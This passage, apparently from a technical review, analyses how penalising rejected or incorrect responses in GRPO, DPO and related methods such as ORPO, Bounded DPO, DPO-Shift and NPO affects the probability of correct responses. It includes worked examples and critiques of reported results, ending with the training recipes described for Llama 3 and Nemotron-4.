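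Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, penalised responses freshly sampled from the model. The negated NLL loss has no factor that weakens the training signal as a response becomes less likely, but sampling has a similar effect. A response with probability 0.05 appears in about one sample in twenty, and as training lowers that probability, the response is sampled and penalised less often.

In the earlier example with four possible answers, the correct one, 72, starts with a probability of 0.10. The small-step formula gives the effect on 72 of penalising each wrong answer, as a relative change in its probability per unit of step size:

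| Penalised answer | Share of samples | Change in the probability of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 60% | +0.27 |
| 24 | 25% | −0.09 |
| 144 | 5% | −0.29 |
| Average over all samples | – | +0.12 |

Penalising 144, a rare wrong answer, squeezes probability towards 96 and away from the correct answer, 72. But the model writes 96 twelve times as often as 144, so most penalties fall on 96 and spread its probability over the alternatives. On average, 72 gains probability and 96 loses it. Training on a fixed dataset in which 144 is always the rejected answer would have the opposite effect, as Ren and Sutherland's account predicts.

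On average, correct-only and incorrect-only training push the model in the same direction, because lowering the total probability of incorrect responses is the same as raising the total for correct ones. The two methods differ because each update uses only a few samples. Zhu and colleagues also used clipping and division by response length in both methods, which adds further differences.

Suppose the model has a common correct response, a rare correct one and a wrong one. The table shows the effect of a single update of size 1 on one sampled response:

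| Update | "She sold 72 clips" | "The answer is 72" | "The answer is 96" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.650 |
| Reward for "She sold 72 clips" | 0.610 | 0.048 | 0.342 |
| Penalty on "The answer is 96" | 0.442 | 0.057 | 0.500 |

Penalising the wrong response raises the probability of both correct responses. Rewarding one correct response slightly lowers the probability of the other, and the rewarded response then appears in more samples and receives more rewards. Over many updates, this can leave the model with only one way of solving each problem, which would explain why training only on correct responses did badly at large $k$.

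### Penalties that hold back correct answers

A penalty still has some side effects when responses are sampled from the current model. If a share $p$ of a group's responses is correct, GRPO gives each correct response a weight of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each incorrect one a weight of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With two correct responses out of eight, the weights are 1.73 and −0.58, and with six they are 0.58 and −1.73. GRPO therefore penalises an incorrect response most heavily on problems the model usually solves.

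Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how penalising incorrect responses affects correct ones. For each problem, they reset the model, made one GRPO update and calculated the change in the log-probability of the correct responses in the group. They then repeated the update without the penalties.

With the full update, correct responses to many problems gained little probability, and some lost it, especially in a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. Deng and colleagues call this "lazy likelihood displacement". Removing the penalties often made the gains several times larger, but in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B the correct responses to some problems gained more with the penalties.

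The smallest gains occurred where the incorrect responses were almost right. Asked to count the odd primes below 30, the model gave one incorrect response that listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of its final list and answered 8 instead of 9. Other responses had the right answer in the wrong format. Deng and colleagues explain these results by extending Razin and colleagues' analysis of hidden vectors from pairs of responses to groups. They then use it to score each token of an incorrect response by how much penalising that token is expected to hold back the correct responses. In the primes example, high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", all of which belong in a correct solution.

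They then reduced the penalty on the highest-scoring tokens, a method they call NTHR, and compared average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.1 |
| GRPO without penalties | 39.8 |
| GRPO | 41.1 |
| NTHR | 41.9 |

Penalties therefore improved accuracy slightly, although they slowed the rise in the probability of correct responses. One of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so solving one more raises the average score by 0.7 points, which is about half of GRPO's lead over training without penalties and nearly all of NTHR's lead over GRPO. Still, NTHR beat GRPO in all five combinations of model and training data that Deng and colleagues tried, with models of up to 3 billion parameters.

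*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theory to models that use a search tool while answering. It predicts that incorrect responses harm correct ones most when the incorrect responses are unlikely under the model or have hidden vectors similar to those of the correct ones.

Yet incorrect responses that resemble correct ones can also be the most useful. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes a model trained to write coherent, well-formatted solutions with wrong answers. Using these as negative samples gave better results than the alternatives across three base models and seven benchmarks, while simpler ways of using negative samples often did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. The two findings are compatible, because a nearly correct solution isolates the mistake but also shares the most text with a correct one. The contrast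 helps training only if the penalty doesn't make the shared text too unlikely.

### Squeezing and exploration

Reinforcement learning often improves pass@1 much more than pass@k at large $k$, and Huo and colleagues attribute this to the squeezing effect. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, its pass@128 on AIME 2025 did not rise steadily with more training.

Their method, SPS, alternates GRPO with short phases in which the model imitates responses it wrote earlier. These can be correct or incorrect, and the selection favours unlikely ones. Imitating them should return some probability to solutions that GRPO has made rare. Averaging their pass@128 results over five competition benchmarks gives:

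| Training problems | 1.5B model, GRPO | 1.5B model, SPS | 7B model, GRPO | 7B model, SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 36.7 | 42.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| 5,000 | 36.0 | 45.3 | 50.7 | 48.7 |
| 10,000 | 37.3 | 45.3 | 47.3 | 51.3 |

Before training, the averages were 40.0 for the 1.5B model and 34.7 for the 7B model. GRPO thus narrowed the range of problems the small model could solve but widened it for the large one. Huo and colleagues suggest that the small model starts with a more concentrated distribution, which GRPO then concentrates further.

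Huo and colleagues' results don't support their statement that SPS consistently beats all the other methods on pass@128. SPS beat GRPO in 16 of the 30 comparisons on individual benchmarks, tied in 8 and lost in 6. In the 7B run with 5,000 problems, SPS also lowered the average accuracy of a single attempt from 8.7 to 5.6 per cent.

Their main experiments include no run without penalties, so they do not show that penalties caused the loss of variety. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, training only on correct answers, without penalties, reduced entropy the most. Rewarding correct answers is therefore enough to concentrate a model's output. Imitating a wider range of responses could help whatever caused the loss of variety.

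### Responses from older or different models

Sampling new responses for every update takes a lot of compute, so trainers often reuse old ones, which are off-policy. Even new samples can be slightly off-policy if the sampler excludes rare tokens and the loss does not account for this. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) studies how such mismatches affect entropy in newer models, including Qwen3.5-2B.

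REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement-learning methods, multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by the response's reward. With rewards of +1 and −1, the loss is the NLL on correct responses minus the NLL on incorrect ones. When the model trains on fresh samples, the penalty on an incorrect response fades as the model stops writing it, but in a dataset of old samples the response remains and is still penalised.

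Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, restore the fading with a weight on each response's gradient:

$$w(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\[1mm] \min\left(\dfrac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)},\,1\right) & \text{if } y \text{ is incorrect,}\end{cases}$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the response. When an incorrect response becomes ten times less likely than when it was sampled, its penalty becomes ten times weaker. Correct responses keep their full weight, so the model can recover one that has become unlikely. For long responses, the penalty fades very quickly. If 200 tokens each fall from a probability of 0.80 to 0.78, the weight drops to about 0.006.

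Le Roux and colleagues tested their method, TOPR, on Llama 3 8B with GSM8K. They sampled 16 solutions per problem before training and used the same solutions throughout. Plain REINFORCE improved accuracy at first, then collapsed, and most of its final responses lacked the required phrase "The answer is". PPO made little progress because it stops learning from a response once that response's probability has changed by more than a set amount. DPO did better than either, but TOPR was the most accurate. Training on only the correct responses was stable but substantially less accurate than TOPR.

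They also varied the balance between the two kinds of response. Subtracting a constant $c$, called a baseline, from the rewards gives correct responses a weight of $1-c$ and incorrect ones $1+c$. If half the responses are correct and $c$ is 0.7, the weights are 0.3 and 1.7, so correct responses receive 15 per cent of the total weight. Accuracy was highest when this share was between 10 and 20 per cent, on both GSM8K and MATH. The best-balanced method of Zhu and colleagues falls in the same range. Their model initially answered 63 per cent of the MATH test correctly, and at one-tenth weight, correct responses would receive about 15 per cent of the total.

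Heavy penalties are only safe if they fade. Arnal and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, shift the balance the other way. According to *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), their method, AsymRE, lowers the baseline from the average reward $\bar r$ to $\bar r-\delta$. With rewards of 1 and 0, half the responses correct and $\delta=0.1$, the weights are +0.6 for correct responses and −0.4 for incorrect ones. The sum that training maximises then splits into two parts:

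$$\sum_i (r_i-\bar r+\delta)\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x)=\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x)+\delta\sum_i\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

The added part trains the model to imitate all the old responses, whether correct or not, which keeps it near the model that generated them. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets the method the same way. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the shift the opposite sign, which would strengthen the penalties. That conflicts with the other descriptions and with the method's stated aim of favouring correct responses.

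Le Roux and colleagues show that guaranteeing stability by lowering the baseline generally means lowering it until no response has a negative weight, which removes the penalties altogether. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that, on off-policy data, AsymRE averaged 48.4 per cent accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4 per cent for GRPO. AsymRE did better on MATH-500, GSM8K and two others, but worse on the competition problems in AMC23 and both AIME tests.

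## Experiments that limit the penalty or add training on the chosen response

DPO guarantees only that the gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows. To make the chosen response gain probability, researchers have either pushed it up harder or pushed the rejected response down less. Both changes raise the ratio $r$ of the push on the chosen response to the push on the rejected one, which DPO keeps at 1. According to Yuan and colleagues' analysis of gradient entanglement, a higher $r$ lets the chosen response gain probability on more pairs, but it also lets the rejected response gain probability on more pairs. The remedies differ mainly in when they raise $r$ and by how much.

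### Adding an NLL term on the chosen response

Pang and colleagues added an NLL term on the chosen response, divided by its length, to the DPO loss. They trained Llama-2-70B-Chat mostly on pairs of its own responses, with 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round for GSM8K. The table gives accuracy after one round. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
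|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Chosen-only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Chosen-only, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO plus NLL | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, DPO plus NLL beats DPO by 11.3 points and chosen-only training by 7.9, so both parts of the loss help. On MATH, DPO alone gives no improvement, and chosen-only training accounts for nearly all the gain. The remaining 0.9 points could be due to chance, even with 5,000 test problems. On ARC-Challenge, by contrast, DPO provides most of the improvement.

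The timing of the imitation matters. The model in the fourth row imitated the same chosen responses before DPO instead of during it, and ended up less accurate on GSM8K and MATH than after chosen-only training. On GSM8K, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell during DPO without the NLL term, especially when the model had already imitated those responses. With the term, the log-probability rose, and accuracy reached 73.1 per cent with or without the earlier imitation.

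Three further rounds with newly sampled pairs raised GSM8K accuracy to 78.0, 81.1 and then 81.6 per cent. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8 per cent, so the second round's gain came mostly from updating the model and sampling again. Pang and colleagues caution that the responses in their pairs were all fairly likely under the model, and that the NLL term may not be necessary for pairs from other sources.

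### When the NLL term takes over

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho and colleagues object that the NLL term has a constant coefficient, $\alpha$. DPO's push on the chosen response has strength $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, which shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. They argue that the NLL term therefore eventually dominates the update and moves the model away from the reference model. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, they calculate that the NLL push is at least ten times as strong as DPO's from the start.

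Their formula omits the division by length, which makes a large difference. For a chosen response of 200 tokens, Pang's loss adds only $1/200 = 0.005$ to the push on its log-probability:

| Margin | DPO's push | NLL push relative to DPO's, without division | NLL push relative to DPO's, divided by 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 84 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 0.002 | 556 | 2.8 |
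| 60 | 0.0002 | 4,044 | 20 |

Without the division, the objection is correct from the first update, and training is close to using only the chosen response, with a slight penalty on the rejected one. With the division, the NLL term outweighs the DPO term only once the margin reaches about 29. This later shift may be useful. The ratio $r$ rises from 1.1 at the start to 3.8 at a margin of 40, so the protection for the chosen response grows during training.

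Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1 per cent of UltraFeedback. DPO plus NLL drove the probability of the chosen responses towards 1 and moved the model far from the reference, as measured by KL divergence. DPO alone also moved the model far from the reference, but it lowered the probability of the chosen responses. Few people would train for so many epochs on so little data, and a model that imitates good responses for that long will memorise them under almost any loss.

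### Acting only when the chosen response falls

DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, leaves DPO alone until the chosen response drops below its reference probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[m - \lambda\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}\right)\right]\right).$$

Below that level, $r$ jumps from 1 to $1+\lambda$. In the earlier example, the margin was 10, and DPO gives a loss of 0.31 regardless of which changes in log-probability produced that margin. With $\lambda = 5$, DPOP gives the same loss if the chosen response gained 5 in log-probability and the rejected one lost 5. If the chosen response instead lost 5 and the rejected one lost 15, DPOP gives a loss of 1.70, and the quickest way to reduce it is to restore the chosen response's log-probability.

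Cho and colleagues point out that DPOP still has DPO's bad minima. The extra penalty is finite for any fixed positive probability of the chosen response, whereas the margin grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. In a toy problem with four possible responses to each prompt, DPOP kept the chosen response's probability from falling but sometimes failed to raise it, and responses outside the pair gained probability instead. In the 100-epoch run, however, training did not move towards the bad minima: the chosen responses became more probable, the rejected ones became less probable, and the model stayed close to the reference model.

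### Combining imitation and contrast in one stage

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) starts from chosen-only training and adds a contrast, with no reference model. *ORPO* defines the odds of a response as $P/(1-P)$, where $P$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P^+ - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{P^+/(1-P^+)}{P^-/(1-P^-)}\right).$$

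Dropping the reference model halves the number of forward passes per batch. ASFT is a similar method that applies the sigmoid to each response's odds separately.

The derivative of the second term pushes $\log P^-$ down with strength

$$\lambda\,\frac{o^-}{o^+ + o^-}\cdot\frac{1}{1-P^-},$$

where $o^+$ and $o^-$ are the two odds. When $P^+$ is 0.5, this simplifies to $\lambda P^-/(1-P^-)$, the same factor as in the unlikelihood loss. ORPO's penalty therefore fades as the rejected response becomes unlikely, although it uses one average for the entire response. Hong, Lee and Thorne, who proposed the method, write that the $1-P$ in the denominator amplifies the gradient when $P$ is low. It does the opposite, since $1/(1-P)$ is 5 at a probability of 0.8 and 1.1 at 0.1.

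They chose the odds ratio over the plain probability ratio because it suppresses rejected responses less. When a rejected response is rare, the odds ratio pushes it down only about $1-P^+$ times as hard as the probability ratio does. In their test on UltraFeedback, the probability ratio quickly took the average log-probability of a rejected token below −4, a typical probability of less than 0.02. The odds ratio did so only after the model had begun to overfit.

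#### Results against chosen-only training

Hong, Lee and Thorne trained OPT models of three sizes and used a separate reward model to compare the models' responses. The table shows ORPO's win rates.

| Model | Against chosen-only, HH-RLHF | Against chosen-only, UltraFeedback | Against DPO, HH-RLHF | Against DPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 84.0% | 73.2% | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| OPT-350M | 82.7% | 80.5% | 49.4% | 50.5% |
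| OPT-1.3B | 78.0% | 69.4% | 70.9% | 57.8% |

ORPO clearly beats chosen-only training here, but it ran for up to ten epochs, while chosen-only training ran for one. The best ORPO checkpoint was selected by its loss on held-out data. Some of ORPO's advantage could come from training on the chosen responses more times.

The same problem affects their results on larger models. Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) won 6.35 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after ORPO, 0.78 per cent after chosen-only training followed by DPO, and 0.11 per cent after chosen-only training alone. Llama-2 7B scored 9.44 per cent after ORPO, but neither baseline produced output that the researchers could evaluate. Imitating good responses does not normally make a 7B model's output unusable, so those baselines probably had a fault unrelated to the missing penalty. A fair test would set $\lambda$ to zero and keep everything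 else the same.

Hong, Lee and Thorne did vary $\lambda$ among positive values when training Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback:

| λ | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rises | Does not fall |
| 0.5 | Rises | Falls |
| 1.0 | Falls | Falls further |

The ratio $r$ explains this pattern. If both geometric means are 0.5, the chosen response gets 11 times the push of the rejected one at $\lambda = 0.1$ but only twice the push at $\lambda = 1$. Even with its NLL term, ORPO does not guarantee that the chosen response becomes more likely. Chosen responses did become more likely when OPT-350M was trained on HH-RLHF with the same $\lambda$ of 1, so the safe range of $\lambda$ depends on the model and the data.

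On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions graded by GPT-4, the Mistral model with $\lambda = 1$ did worse than the one with $\lambda = 0.1$ on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better on science, humanities and role-play, even though its chosen responses had become less likely. The best ORPO models used $\lambda = 0.1$, where the penalty was too weak to make rejected responses less likely. The penalty could still have widened the gap between the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses by slowing the rise for rejected ones.

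### Bounding the gain from suppression

Bounded DPO, which Cho and colleagues propose in *Rethinking DPO*, limits how much the loss can improve through the rejected response alone. It replaces that response's probability in the margin with a mixture of the trained and reference models:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(y^-\mid x) = \lambda\,p_\theta(y^-\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x).$$

The mixture probability of a response is at least $(1-\lambda)$ times its reference probability. With $\lambda = 0.5$, reducing the rejected response's probability to zero adds at most 0.69 to the margin, which at $\beta = 0.1$ lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.659. Reducing the loss further requires making the chosen response more likely.

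For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the loss reaches its minimum only when the chosen response has probability 1. They also prove that if the loss falls at every step, the probability of the chosen response stays at or above $(1-\lambda)$ times its reference value, which is half that value at $\lambda = 0.5$. This guarantee does not extend to each pair in a large dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

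The bound also switches off the penalty very early for long responses. Relative to the push on the chosen response, the push on the rejected one has strength

$$\frac{\lambda\,p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{mix}}(y^-\mid x)},$$

which at $\lambda = 0.5$ starts at 0.5. In the earlier example of 200 tokens that each drop from a probability of 0.80 to 0.78, it falls to 0.006. From then on, Bounded DPO is almost chosen-only training, with a weight that fades as the chosen response gains probability.

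Bounded DPO's results could therefore come more from imitation than from a better penalty. The main results do not include a run with $\lambda = 0$, which would test this by removing the rejected response and keeping the rest of the loss. They do include ordinary chosen-only training, which scored 23.0 on IFEval with the 0.5B Qwen model, compared with 27.2 for Bounded DPO. But Bounded DPO started from the model that chosen-only training had produced, so it also had more training.

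In *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (ICLR 2025), Mao and colleagues present the bidirectional negative feedback loss, which also makes the penalty fade. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/p$, which shrinks as a chosen token becomes likely but grows as a rejected one becomes rare. Their loss makes the derivative shrink in both cases. It treats each response separately, so it needs no pairs. They report that it matched the best methods on question answering and damaged reasoning less. The growth of $1/p$ cancels when training acts on logits, as in the similar analyses of DPO, but a fading loss still avoids the constant push of negated NLL.

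### Weakening the penalty on every pair

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's log-probability ratio by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1, which is either constant or changes steadily over training. The ratio $r$ is $1/f$, and the factor applies equally to every pair.

For one small step, with $g_+$ and $g_-$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the chosen response changes in proportion to

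$$\|g_+\|^2 - f\,\langle g_+, g_-\rangle.$$

Lowering $f$ helps the chosen response only when the inner product is positive. Yang and colleagues measured the inner product on the UltraFeedback test set with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and found that it was positive for 71.4 per cent of pairs. For the other pairs, the penalty was raising the probability of the chosen response, so weakening the penalty reduced that gain. They also found that lowering $f$ would slow the margin's growth for 81.7 per cent of pairs, so they recommend keeping $f$ close to 1.

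One UltraFeedback pair has the same response, "Female.", as both chosen and rejected. Under DPO the two gradients cancel, so the pair has no effect on training. Under DPO-Shift a gradient with weight $1-f$ remains and makes the response more likely, which is equivalent to a small amount of training on the chosen response alone. When the two responses in a pair are nearly identical, DPO-Shift has a similar effect on the words they share.

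Yang and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B could score higher on MT-Bench with DPO-Shift than with DPO. Chosen responses were more likely after DPO-Shift than after DPO and, as predicted, their margin over rejected responses was smaller.

### Weakening the penalty on unlikely responses

The squeezing calculation suggests a more selective remedy, because a penalty does most harm when the rejected response is already unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected response's log-probability ratio by a gate

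$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s-\tau)\big),$$

where $s$ summarises how likely the response currently is. Training treats $g$ as a fixed number at each step, so the model cannot reduce the loss by manipulating it.

In one version, $s$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and $\tau$ is 0.10. A mean of 0.8 leaves the penalty at full strength, 0.10 halves it and 0.05 cuts it to 8 per cent. In the other version, $s$ is the tenth percentile of the token probabilities and $\tau$ is 0.005. This gate never cuts the penalty below 44 per cent of full strength, so it is much weaker than the word "gate" suggests.

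Gating also keeps the upward push on the chosen response strong for longer. The loss counts only part of the fall in the rejected response's probability, so the margin used in the loss grows more slowly and the factor that scales DPO's gradient shrinks less. For Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF, this factor fell by 43.5 per cent during the measured part of DPO training and by about 25 per cent with either gate.

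Mouiche and Bahi compared several methods on that model. IPO trains towards a fixed margin, and Cal-DPO adds a separate target for each response's log-probability ratio. The "both responses first" row gives results for Ren and Sutherland's method of training the model to imitate both responses before DPO. All figures are changes in log-probability.

| Method | Margin | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
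|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Both responses first, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO, geometric mean | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gated DPO, tenth percentile | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

Gated DPO preserves other responses far better than DPO does, but it also reaches a much smaller margin, and stopping DPO early might preserve them too. The comparison with IPO is more informative because both methods reached a margin of 8.5, and gated DPO kept the chosen and unrelated responses more likely than IPO did. Cal-DPO came close to gated DPO without a gate, so controlling the size of each change can achieve much of the same effect.

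With gating, the chosen responses gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. But ordinary DPO did not always cause the drop that gating prevents. Under ordinary DPO, LLaMA-7B's chosen responses lost only 0.06 on HH-RLHF and gained 1.13 on UltraFeedback.

A gate for the whole response also misses isolated rare tokens. If "twice" has a probability of 0.05 in a rejected solution and the other 199 tokens have 0.8, neither the mean nor the tenth percentile comes near its threshold. The penalty on "twice" stays at full strength, even though the loss pushes an unlikely token hardest in a case like this. Bounded DPO would respond to how far the response's probability has fallen rather than how low it is. A drop from 0.80 to 0.78 per token nearly removes the penalty in Bounded DPO, but the gate leaves it at full strength.

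### When there is no chosen response

Sometimes a trainer knows what a model should not write but has no better response to offer. This is common in unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, adapted DPO to this case by dropping the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

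Its gradient is that of the negated NLL loss multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2\,p_\theta(y^-\mid x)^\beta}{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)^\beta + p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)^\beta}.$$

The weight $w$ is 1 at the start of training, so the two losses begin identically. As the response becomes less likely, $w$ shrinks towards zero, and a larger $\beta$ makes it shrink sooner. With $\beta$ at 1, $w$ shrinks about as fast as the weight that Le Roux and colleagues put on old incorrect responses. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the loss approaches negated NLL.

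To see how much this slows a collapse, suppose that an update with a weight of 1 always lowers the response's log-probability by 1. Treating the updates as continuous gives these totals for $\beta = 0.1$:

| Fall in log-probability | Updates with negated NLL | Updates with negative preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 42 |
| 40 | 40 | 288 |
| 60 | 60 | 2,042 |

The fall is proportional to the number of updates under negated NLL, but roughly to the logarithm of that number under negative preference optimization. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for a simpler model and describe the collapse under negative preference optimization as exponentially slower. In their experiments on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget facts about invented authors, their methods kept the output sensible, while negated NLL made it nonsensical.

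The loss can still cause a slower collapse. It has no finite minimum in the log-probability, and each update points in the same direction as before, so training can still shift probability towards the most likely output. Like negated NLL, the loss also gives no information about what to write instead, so trainers can add an NLL term on data that the model should retain.

### Chosen probability and response quality

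Cho and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the remedies for paired data. In the table below, the probabilities of the chosen responses come from their 100-epoch run with a 0.5B Qwen model, and the scores come from separate, more conventional training.

| Method | Chosen probability in the 100-epoch run | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Falls | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
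| DPO plus NLL | Rises towards 1 | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | Rises moderately | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO | Rises moderately | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

DPO plus NLL raised the probability of the chosen responses most but had the lowest GSM8K score. DPOP also raised it but did slightly worse than DPO on IFEval with the 7B model. The differences are small, and each score comes from one training run. The 0.5B model's prompt-level IFEval accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the sampling of the 541 test items alone.

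In Pang and colleagues' results, too, accuracy did not track the chosen responses' log-probability. During DPO without the NLL term, that log-probability barely rose on either ARC-Challenge or MATH, but accuracy improved by 5 points on ARC-Challenge and not at all on MATH. In the safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, filtering pairs by CHES score produced more refusals than adding the NLL term did, even though the chosen responses lost probability.

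The GSM8K results for DPO plus NLL also differ greatly between the two groups. Pang and colleagues scored 11.3 points higher than with DPO alone, while Cho and colleagues scored 0.5 points lower. Pang and colleagues trained a 70B model on its own responses. Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5B model on a ready-made dataset, after first training it to imitate the chosen responses. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, as could how each group weighted the NLL term.

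The gate has the weakest evidence on response quality. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared responses to 30 prompts from Pythia-410M and LLaMA-7B models trained with gated and ungated versions of four losses. The gated version won between 52.0 and 68.7 per cent of the time in each of the 32 comparisons. A win rate from 30 prompts has a standard error of about 9 points, and the comparisons use the same prompts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Mouiche and Bahi leave human judgements and standard benchmarks to future work.

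Most of these results come from the people who proposed the method being tested, and apart from Pang's 70B model, the models have at most 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues report that DPO-Shift largely fixes likelihood displacement, but in Mouiche and Bahi's independent test on Pythia-410M, it reduced the drop in the chosen responses' log-probability only from 11.9 to 10.6. The margin also did not shrink, although the theory predicts that it should. The two groups used different models, and the result depends on the choice of $f$, so the disagreement may be due to tuning as much as to the method.

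## What model developers report doing

Some developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, publish reports on the training. These models are often much larger than those used in controlled experiments, and the reports describe problems that appeared at that scale.

### Formatting tokens and the NLL term in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta ran six rounds of training, each consisting of supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). For much of the supervised data, the latest model generated 10 to 30 responses per prompt, and a reward model selected the best one to imitate. Only the DPO stage penalised rejected responses, using comparisons made by human annotators.

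Meta's annotators rated how strongly they preferred the chosen response on a four-level scale. Meta used only pairs from the top two levels, which avoided penalising many rejected responses that were nearly as good as the chosen ones. It relied mainly on the newest pairs, whose responses came from the best models of earlier rounds, so the data was closer to on-policy. Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially on IFEval.

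One of Meta's two changes to the DPO loss was to leave out formatting tokens in both the chosen and rejected responses. These include headers, which mark where a message comes from and where it goes, and termination tokens, which mark the end of a turn. With these tokens in the loss, models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of a response or stopped abruptly. Meta hypothesises that a token appearing in both responses creates a conflict, because training has to make it more and less likely at once.

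The softmax calculation suggests when this does harm. A header at the start of both responses follows the same prompt, so DPO raises and lowers its logit by the same amount. A termination token follows different text in each response. Suppose its probability is 0.99 at the end of the chosen response and 0.90 at the end of the rejected one. DPO then raises its logit in proportion to 0.01 and lowers it in proportion to 0.10. If the network treats the two contexts alike, the token becomes less likely overall and the model tends to write past the point where it should stop. If the two probabilities are swapped, the token becomes more likely and the model may stop too soon.

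Meta's second change was to add an NLL term on the chosen response, with a weight of 0.2, to preserve formatting and keep the chosen response from losing probability. Meta calls the term similar to that of Pang and colleagues, who divided theirs by response length, but does not say whether it did the same. With Meta's $\beta$ of 0.1 and an average response of 284 tokens, the NLL term would at first push up the chosen response's probability four times as strongly as DPO does if it is not divided by length, and 1.4 per cent as strongly if it is. Meta does not compare scores with and without either change.

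Meta also used faulty responses without penalising them. Training the 405B model on its own generated code did not help and could make the model worse. Meta then ran the programs, returned any errors to the model and had it try again. About 20 per cent of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the dialogues that passed every check.

### Good rejected responses in Nemotron-4

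Nvidia saw likelihood displacement when it trained a 340-billion-parameter model with DPO. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell steadily while the gap between them grew, even when the chosen responses were good. With long enough training the model overfitted, and when it improved on one benchmark, such as MT-Bench, it usually got worse on another, such as MMLU.

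Nvidia added a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term on the chosen response, partly because its preference pairs did not come from the reference model. It also selected pairs with high-quality chosen responses, so that the term would not train the model to imitate poor ones.

Nvidia gave the negative log-likelihood (NLL) term a weight between 0.00001 and 0.001, far below Meta's 0.2, but its $\beta$ was also tiny, between 0.0003 and 0.003. If $\beta$ is 0.001 and the NLL weight is 0.0001, the NLL gradient on the preferred response starts at a fifth of DPO's, assuming the NLL term is not divided by length. A weight that works well in one recipe may therefore not suit another. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tested five weights between 0.01 and 0.5, and 0.03 scored best on AlpacaEval 2.

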